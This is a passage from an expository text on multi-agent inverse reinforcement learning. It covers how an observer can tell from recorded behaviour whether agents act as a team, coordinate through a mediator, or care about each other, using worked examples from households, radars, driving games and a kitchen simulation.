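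A real mediator may have power over the agents or may only advise them. Suppose two drivers are merging, and each can slow down or keep going. If both slow down, each gets 6. If only one does, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither does, both get 0. A controller they had to obey would tell both to slow down, for a total of 12. But a driver who can ignore advice and knows the other will slow down would rather keep going and get 7.

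An adviser can do better by making its advice less predictable. Half the time it tells both drivers to slow down, and the rest of the time it picks one at random to keep going and tells the other to slow down. Each driver hears only their own instruction. A driver who hears "slow down" knows that the other is slowing down too with probability two thirds. The driver then earns about 4.67 on average whether they follow the advice or ignore it, so they have no reason to disobey. A driver who hears "keep going" knows that the other will slow down, and is happy to comply. This is a correlated equilibrium, and its expected total of 10.5 is the highest that advice alone can achieve in this game.

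Because these drivers' joint actions vary, an observer who assumed a central controller would wrongly infer that it makes no difference whether one driver slows down or both do, although the true totals are 9 and 12.

Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, developed an inverse method for correlated equilibrium. They allow the players' actions to be correlated, as though a traffic light had signalled to each of them. They assume that the players prefer joint behaviour with low regret, not that they maximize their total reward. Regret here is what a player could gain by departing from the signal. Each player's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and distance, but the observer doesn't know the weights. The method therefore requires that its prediction have no more regret than the recorded behaviour, whatever the weights are. Among the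 predictions that meet this requirement, it chooses the one with the highest entropy.

Correlated actions don't prove that there is a mediator. Waugh and colleagues (2013, extended version) note that players who can't communicate may still come to correlate their actions over repeated games if each independently follows a simple learning rule.

Whether agents must obey the mediator or can ignore its advice also matters to anyone who wants to replace the mediator. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) consider a navigation app that learns from an earlier version of itself. If drivers follow every instruction, the problem is essentially single-agent imitation, with a joint policy in place of one agent's policy. If drivers can ignore a route they dislike, the new app must also learn how the old one would have responded when they did. Tang and colleagues prove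 that a learner can match the expert exactly in every situation the expert reaches and still give some agent an incentive to deviate, one that grows in proportion to the length of the task.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how this can happen. A robot trained on recordings of the two cooperating players might learn to always cooperate. It would reproduce every recorded move, but a self-interested partner could defect in every round and gain 2 each time, because the recordings contain no punishment for the robot to copy. Tang and colleagues propose one method for demonstrations that cover such situations and another for an expert who can answer questions about them. An observer who has only recordings of players who never defect can use neither method.

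## Testing for a team and measuring concern for others

Two players who cooperate because they fear retaliation can produce the same recorded behavior as two players who share a reward. To distinguish the two cases, an observer needs data in which the group's circumstances change, such as the prices it faces, who receives its income, or who belongs to it. Some prior knowledge of the agents' rewards also helps.

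### What a single utility rules out

Economists have tested the team assumption on families. The simplest model of a household treats it as one decision maker with one utility function. An observer can sometimes show that this model is false without knowing anything about the utility function.

Suppose a couple buys tea and coffee. In week one, each drink costs 1 per cup, and they buy 8 teas and 2 coffees for 10. In week two, tea still costs 1 but coffee costs 2, and they buy 2 teas and 8 coffees for 18. The week-two basket would also have cost 10 in week one, so a single utility must rank the week-one basket at least as high. But the week-one basket would have cost only 12 in week two, leaving 6 to spend on more of both drinks, so the same utility must rank the week-two basket strictly higher. No utility that increases with both drinks can satisfy both requirements.

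Afriat's theorem gives the general test. Write $x_t$ for the basket that the household buys on occasion $t$ and $p_t$ for the prices. The purchases fit some increasing, concave utility exactly when there are numbers $u_t$ and positive numbers $m_t$ such that

$$u_s-u_t\;\le\;m_t\,(p_t\cdot x_s-p_t\cdot x_t)\quad\text{for every pair of occasions } s,t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the utility of the basket and $m_t$ is the value of a little more money. For the couple, the inequalities require $u_2\le u_1$ and $u_1\le u_2-6m_2$, which cannot both hold.

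The couple may still be using their money efficiently. If one drinks only tea and the other only coffee, they wasted nothing in either week and changed only how they divided the money. Chiappori's *collective model* allows for this. The household maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and the weights can depend on circumstances such as who brings in the income. So a household that fails Afriat's test can't have one fixed team reward, but it could be a team whose weights have shifted.

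Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997) point out in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* that a single family utility also implies *income pooling*, meaning that only the sum of the husband's and wife's incomes should affect what they buy. Earnings are a poor test of this, because a wife who earns more may also work longer hours and buy more ready meals, whoever controls the money. Lundberg and colleagues instead used a policy change in the late 1970s, when the United Kingdom transferred a substantial child allowance to wives. Families then spent more on children's clothing, which counts against pooling. Economists who later studied the same change found no similar shift among couples without children, so a general change in tastes is an unlikely explanation.

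A couple can also pass the pooling test without being a team. Suppose each partner keeps some income and puts the rest towards heating, which both enjoy. If partner $i$ keeps $x_i$ and they spend $G$ on heating between them, partner $i$'s utility is $\log x_i+\log G$. A self-interested partner contributes until $x_i=G$, so with a combined income of 90, each partner keeps 30 and 30 goes to heating. This is true whether their incomes are 45 and 45 or 55 and 35, because the partner with more income pays more of the bill. They therefore pool their income perfectly, as far as an economist can see. But a team maximizing the sum of their utilities would spend 45 on heating and leave each partner 22.5. An observer who took pooling as proof of a team would infer that heating matters half as much to the couple as it does. (This is another potential game, so its equilibrium looks like one planner's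 choice.)

### Are the radars coordinating?

*Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* (Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler, 2022) applies the household test to radars that adjust their signals to what they observe. A target uses the test to determine whether several radars tracking it are sharing a limited supply of power efficiently. In the model, the target's manoeuvres act as prices and the radars' signals as purchases. The target can measure the total signal but only part of each radar's signal.

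Their method, which Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen devised for households, looks for a way to divide the total among the radars that fits the partial measurements and makes each radar's share satisfy Afriat's inequalities on its own. In a simulation, three coordinating radars passed this test over ten rounds, as did five of 100 sets of random signals.

Random signals are easy to rule out, but a radar that maximized its own utility within its own power budget would satisfy its inequalities even if it had never communicated with the others. If all the radars did this, no transfer of power could help one without hurting another, because each radar's utility depends only on its own signal. These independent radars would therefore meet Snow and colleagues' definition of coordination.

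Snow and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Statistical Detection of Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network*, state the result for weights that never change, which is too strong a claim. The tea drinker and the coffee drinker each satisfy Afriat's inequalities separately, yet no fixed weights can explain both weeks. Fixed weights also require that, in every round, a little more power be worth the same to every radar once the weights are applied. Adding that requirement would make the test stricter, and radars with separate budgets would often fail it.

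Real receivers are also noisy, so even coordinating radars may seem to violate the inequalities. Snow and Krishnamurthy calculate the smallest allowance that would make the inequalities hold, and the probability that noise could account for an allowance at least that large. If the probability is below a chosen threshold, say 5%, they reject coordination, so coordinating radars fail the test at most 5% of the time. But the test presumes that the radars are coordinating, so a noisier receiver makes it easier for any group to pass.

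### Comparing possible teams

An observer who already knows what each agent wants can directly compare explanations of their behaviour. In Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues' *Coordinate to cooperate or compete* (2016), two people move coloured circles around a grid. Each attempted move loses a player 1 point. Reaching a goal earns 10 points and ends the round, so both players can earn the 10 points only if they reach a goal on the same turn.

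In the model, players plan either cooperatively or competitively. A cooperative player imagines a single "group-agent" that controls both circles and maximizes $wU_1+(1-w)U_2$, and carries out its own part of the plan. A competitive player maximizes its own reward, expecting the other player to head for its own goal as though it were alone. The model then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each kind of planning from a player's moves so far.

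How much an observer can learn from the players' moves depends on the game. Suppose the observer initially considers the players equally likely to be cooperative or competitive, and cooperative players would both reach their goals in 90% of rounds. In a coordination game, competitive players might both succeed in 60% of rounds, because joint success also serves their own interests. One joint success would then raise the probability that the players are cooperative only from 50% to 60%. In a social dilemma, where a player can gain at the other's expense, competitive players might both succeed in only 5% of rounds, so one joint success would raise the probability to about 95%.

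Unequal weights $w$ can reflect a convention between players rather than greater concern for one player's reward. In one game, one player has to go around the other. The player who goes around earns 7 and the one who waits earns 9, so the total is 16 either way, and a group-agent with equal weights is indifferent to who goes around. If the weight on player 1 is above one half, player 2 goes around. Players in the model update $w$ after each round, so a player who went around once will probably do so again. An observer could therefore infer unequal weights from a pair who had only settled on who goes around.

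About 50 pairs of people played each of four games for 30 rounds. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used each pair's earlier rounds to predict whether both players would reach their goals in the next one. Across pairs, predicted and actual rates of joint success had a correlation of 0.96 or 0.97 in every game. For models with only one kind of planning, the correlation was between 0.60 and 0.91 in the two coordination games, and between −0.09 and 0.45 in the two social dilemmas. This is good evidence that people switch between the two kinds of planning. However, because pairs tend to repeat themselves, it would have been useful to compare these results with a prediction that each pair would do the same as last time.

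With three agents, the observer must also work out which agents are on the same side. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) builds the possible group structures from best responses and *joint planning*, which treats some of the agents as one planner who maximizes the sum of their rewards. Combined, these can describe, for example, an agent trying to counter an alliance between the other two.

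They tested the model on nine animated stag hunts, each with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare was worth 1 to the hunter who caught it. A stag took at least two hunters to catch and was worth 20, shared among its captors. Thirty-seven people watched each scene a few moves at a time and rated how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. Their average ratings correlated at 0.90 with the model's. In one scene, hunters B and C seemed to be cornering a stag until C went for a hare at the last minute, and both the people's ratings and the model's reversed. People's predictions of the hunters' next moves correlated at 0.74 with the model's, compared with 0.38 for a model without joint planning.

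These correlations show that the model matches people's intuitions about teams, but the intuitions could be wrong. Two hunters who catch a stag get 10 each, against 1 for a hare, so a self-interested hunter who expects a partner to come will also go for the stag. The self-interested hunters in Shum and colleagues' model don't expect a partner, because they assume that others act without any strategy. Hunting stag together therefore looks like evidence of a team, but it would be much weaker evidence if the observer allowed for self-interested hunters who anticipate each other.

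Both studies also gave the model the players' rewards. An observer doing IRL doesn't have them, and must average over all the rewards that the agents might have:

$$P(\text{data}\mid\text{team})=\int P(\text{data}\mid R,\text{team})\,P(R)\,dR,$$

and similarly for self-interest. If the observer knows the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is strong evidence against a team. If the payoffs are unknown, a team that likes defecting would explain the behaviour just as well, and the result depends on how plausible the observer considered such a team beforehand.

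### When teammates don't know each other's rewards

Strangers who join a rescue team may share goals without knowing it. In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath infer a separate reward for each agent and allow the agents to be unsure about each other. The observer first lists some reward profiles that a teammate might have, such as caring only about the task. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out what each agent would have come to believe by watching its teammate. With these beliefs, it runs maximum-entropy IRL for one agent at a time, simulating the teammate as that agent believes it to be.

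The researchers tested this on a simulated medic and explorer searching a grid for victims. To evacuate a victim, both had to act in the same place at the same time, so each agent's best action depended on what it expected the other to do. The medic could call for help, and the explorer had a reward for approaching when the medic called. The table shows the explorer's true reward weights and those the researchers inferred from 16 recordings under different assumptions about what the explorer believed.

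| Explorer's reward for | True weight | Explorer knows the medic's reward | Profiles include the true one | Profiles omit the true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching a teammate who calls | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Searching | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Evacuating victims | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

The explorer knew the medic's reward, so the first assumption was correct, yet the reward inferred under it gave almost no weight to answering calls. All three inferred rewards led to similar behaviour, with 2.6 to 2.8 evacuations per run, compared with 2.9 in the recordings. They are therefore adequate for predicting the team's results, but they differ in how much they imply the explorer cares about helping, which is what someone testing for a team would want to know. When the researchers assumed that each agent believed its teammate had the opposite goals, the weights never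 converged.

Allowing for mistaken beliefs also creates an ambiguity. An agent that stays away from a teammate may not want to help, or it may want to help but not expect the teammate to do its part. A reward for answering calls is ambiguous too, because the explorer may care about the medic's success or simply like answering calls.

### Trying new partners

Another possible check is to infer each agent's reward separately and see whether the rewards agree. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, expect their method to find nearly identical rewards for purely cooperative agents. But agents can cooperate without sharing a reward. In one of their test games, agents collect gems, and the most valuable ones count only when both agents are standing on such gems at the same time, so even two self-interested agents would coordinate to collect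 them.

The inferred rewards can also look cooperative when the true ones are not. Fu and colleagues show this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers approach a junction. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both go straight, they crash and lose 10 each. In the recordings, driver 1 always swerves and driver 2 always goes straight. Fu and colleagues solved a separate problem for each driver and inferred that driver 1 gets 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, whatever driver 2 does. Driver 2 gets 0.267 for going straight and −0.233 for swerving. Under these rewards, each driver seems to be doing what it likes best, with no conflict between them.

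These rewards predict the original pair's behavior perfectly, but not what would happen with new partners. If two drivers both had driver 2's inferred reward, they would both go straight and crash.

Fu and colleagues measured this problem in a simulated auction where the winner pays the highest bid. They inferred one bidder's reward from auctions against three others, then lowered the average value the others placed on the item. The table shows the bidder's average payoff when it acted on each version of its reward and when it repeated its original strategy.

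| Bidder's strategy | Original opponents | New opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on its true reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Repeats its original strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Acts on a reward learned by a neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Acts on a reward with only its valuation unknown | 0.252 | 0.458 |

When the opponents changed, the neural network's reward did no better than copying. The more restricted reward did almost as well as the true one because the observer already knew the auction's rules and had to infer only how much the bidder valued the item. Fu and colleagues call a reward *player-agnostic* if, whatever policies the other agents follow, the most the agent can earn under the inferred reward is close to the most it can earn under the true one. They suggest learning such a reward by watching the same agent with different opponents, but they didn't try it.

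Changing partners is especially useful for finding out whether agents care about each other. Unlike a selfish agent, an agent that cares about its partners wants different things when it has different partners.

### Measuring altruism

In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis use changes of partner to measure this concern. Agent $i$ has an *intrinsic reward* $r_i$, which is what it wants for itself, and an *altruism level* $\lambda_i$. In a group $g$ of $n$ agents, it acts on the reward

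$$R_{g,i}(s,a)=r_i(s,a_i)+\frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\in g,\;k\neq i}r_k(s,a_k).$$

An agent with altruism level $\lambda_i=0$ is selfish, while one with $\lambda_i=1$ gives the average of the others' rewards as much weight as its own. If every agent has $\lambda_i=n-1$, they all maximize the same total, as the team assumption requires. If every agent has $\lambda_i=-1$, the game is zero-sum, meaning that the rewards they act on always add up to zero. Suppose three agents have intrinsic rewards of 6, 3 and 0. With altruism levels of 2, each acts on a reward of 9. With levels of −1, they act on rewards of 4.5, 0 and −4.5.

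The neighbours who clear a shared path show why observing one group may not be enough to measure altruism. A selfish neighbour works $b$ hours, where $b$ is the value of an hour's work to each neighbour. With an altruism level of $\lambda$, each works $(1+\lambda)b$ hours. If they each work 6 hours, $b$ could be 6 and $\lambda$ zero, or $b$ could be 3 and $\lambda$ one. Assuming that they are a team of four sets $\lambda$ to 3, so $b$ must be 1.5.

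Now suppose that Ann works 6 hours when she shares a path with Bo and 8 when she shares it with Cy. If an hour's work is worth 4 to Bo and 6 to Cy, then

$$b+4\lambda=6,\qquad b+6\lambda=8,$$

so Ann's altruism level is 1 and an hour is worth 2 to her. If she had worked the same number of hours with both, she would have been selfish. If Bo and Cy had valued the work equally, the second group would have added no information.

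Usually the observer doesn't know what the partners want either, and must infer everyone's rewards and altruism levels together. Villin and Dimitrakakis study when this is possible in a Markov game. They model imperfect agents as Bayesian IRL does, with action probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, and calculate $Q$ given the other agents' policies. For the proof, they assume the observer knows these policies and $\beta$.

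Start with a selfish agent in one group. Write $T_a^{g}$ for the transition probabilities when the agent takes action $a$ and its partners follow their policies in group $g$. Take any function $\phi$ that assigns a number to each state. If we change the agent's reward for every action $a$ by

$$\gamma T_a^{g}\phi-\phi,$$

the agent's behaviour stays the same. In effect, the agent pays $\phi(s)$ to leave state $s$ and receives $\phi(s')$ when it reaches the next state, so in the long run it has no reason to act differently.

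In a second group $g'$ the partners act differently, so the transitions differ too. The agent's intrinsic reward is the same in both groups, so an error in the inferred reward can go unnoticed only if some $\phi$ and $\phi'$ satisfy

$$(I-\gamma T_a^{g})\phi=(I-\gamma T_a^{g'})\phi'\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

Putting these equations side by side gives a matrix with $2|S|$ columns, two for each state. Villin and Dimitrakakis require its rank, the number of independent columns, to be $2|S|-1$. $\phi$ and $\phi'$ must then both equal the same constant, so the observer learns the reward up to an added constant. If the partners in the two groups behave identically, the two halves of the matrix are the same, and the rank can't exceed $|S|$.

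For an agent that cares about others, the observer must also learn the partners' rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if the rank condition holds for every agent and each agent is observed in two groups, the observer can learn everyone's altruism level exactly and everyone's intrinsic reward up to a constant. One extra agent is enough to form the groups. For example, Ann, Bo and Cy can work in three pairs, with each person in two of them. If the observer overestimates Ann's altruism by 0.1, it overstates her total reward by 0.1 times Bo's reward when she is with Bo, and by 0.1 times Cy's when she is with Cy. The observer could cancel one of these errors by changing its estimate of Ann's intrinsic reward, but not both.

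(Villin and Dimitrakakis also say that this kind of noisy equilibrium is unique for a given reward. In the left–right game it isn't when $\beta$ is above 2, because the agents can then mostly go left or mostly go right. The argument from observed policies doesn't seem to need uniqueness, but it matters for any method that computes an equilibrium for each candidate reward.)

### How well the altruism estimates worked

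Villin and Dimitrakakis tried two Bayesian methods. The direct method computes a noisy equilibrium for each candidate reward and checks how well it predicts the recordings. The policy-first method estimates the agents' policies from the recordings, then favours rewards for which each policy is close to a noisy best response to the others. The policy-first method needs much less computation because it never solves for an equilibrium.

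They tested both on random games with three players, 512 states and five actions, with true altruism levels drawn between −5 and 5. Four agents took turns playing, forming four groups of three. Every method received 200 recordings in total, whether from one group or all four. The errors in the next table are scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

| Method | Altruism error, four groups | Altruism error, one group |
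|---|---|---|
| Policy-first | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Inverse Q-learning | not tested | 0.855 |

If random guesses come from the same range as the true levels, always answering zero would score 0.5. The policy-first method with one group was therefore only somewhat better than this, and adding groups made a large difference.

Haynam and colleagues' inverse Q-learning method estimates the value of each agent's actions by averaging over what the others might do. Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted it to the altruism formula but gave it recordings from only one group, so the fair comparison for its error of 0.855 is 0.352, not 0.024.

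The direct method's low error with one group is surprising, since in theory one group leaves altruism ambiguous. The error was probably low because the recordings came from exactly the kind of noisy equilibrium the method assumes, and its prior helped select among the rewards that fit. The method was much less reliable in games with four players, and its performance declined as the number of recordings grew.

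The second experiment used a kitchen game based on *Overcooked*, with 3,420 states. Three chefs worked in pairs. One got an intrinsic reward for delivering meals, another for cooking them, and the third for both. All had altruism levels between −0.25 and 0, so some would get in a colleague's way on purpose, for instance by blocking the cooking pot. With 1,000 recordings, the policy-first method's altruism error was 0.008 using all three pairs and 0.076 using one pair. Inverse Q-learning's error using one pair was 0.080.

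The estimates were less accurate than these errors suggest. If random guesses again range from −5 to 5, a score of 0.008 means the estimates typically missed by about 0.26, as much as the whole range of the chefs' true levels. Assuming that every chef was perfectly selfish would have produced smaller errors.

A more informative test used the inferred rewards to build an artificial partner for a chef. Villin and Dimitrakakis set the partner's altruism at levels from −8 to 8 and compared the chef's performance with what it would have achieved alongside a partner that knew the true rewards. The average error was 0.025 using recordings of all three pairs, 0.330 using one pair, and 0.450 for inverse Q-learning. With the rewards from inverse Q-learning, making the partner more altruistic did not help the chef and sometimes hurt it. This can happen when an observer mistakes spite for a preference.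 For example, if a chef blocks the pot to annoy a colleague and the observer infers that the chef enjoys standing there, an altruistic partner will help it stay there.

### What an altruism level can miss

The method assumes that the agents know each other's intrinsic rewards, which is reasonable for old colleagues but not for the strangers in the rescue team. It also assumes that an agent is equally altruistic towards everyone. If an hour's work is worth 4 to both Bo and Cy, Ann may still work longer with Cy because she likes him better. With $b=2$, an altruism level of 1 towards Bo and 1.5 towards Cy gives the same 6 and 8 hours as before. Observing Ann with more partners could reveal the mistake, but only if the observer considers that her altruism may differ between partners.

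The experiments used simulated agents in environments small enough to calculate values exactly. The method has not yet been tested on recordings of people, whose altruism may vary with mood, history or who is watching.

An observer can also mistake an unseen agreement for altruism. In a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 3 if both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0, let $\lambda$ be the weight a player puts on the other's payoff. Without an agreement, a player facing a cooperator will cooperate only if $3+3\lambda\ge5$, or $\lambda\ge2/3$. A contract that fines defectors can make selfish players cooperate too, and an observer who doesn't know about it will conclude that they care about each other. Giving them new partners would reveal the error if the contract covered only the original pair, but not if everyone had signed it.

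If every agent had an altruism level of exactly $n-1$, that would show that they share a reward, but not that their joint policy is team-optimal. Two hunters with this level of altruism could still keep hunting hare. The altruism method can allow for this because it requires only that each hunter respond well to the other.
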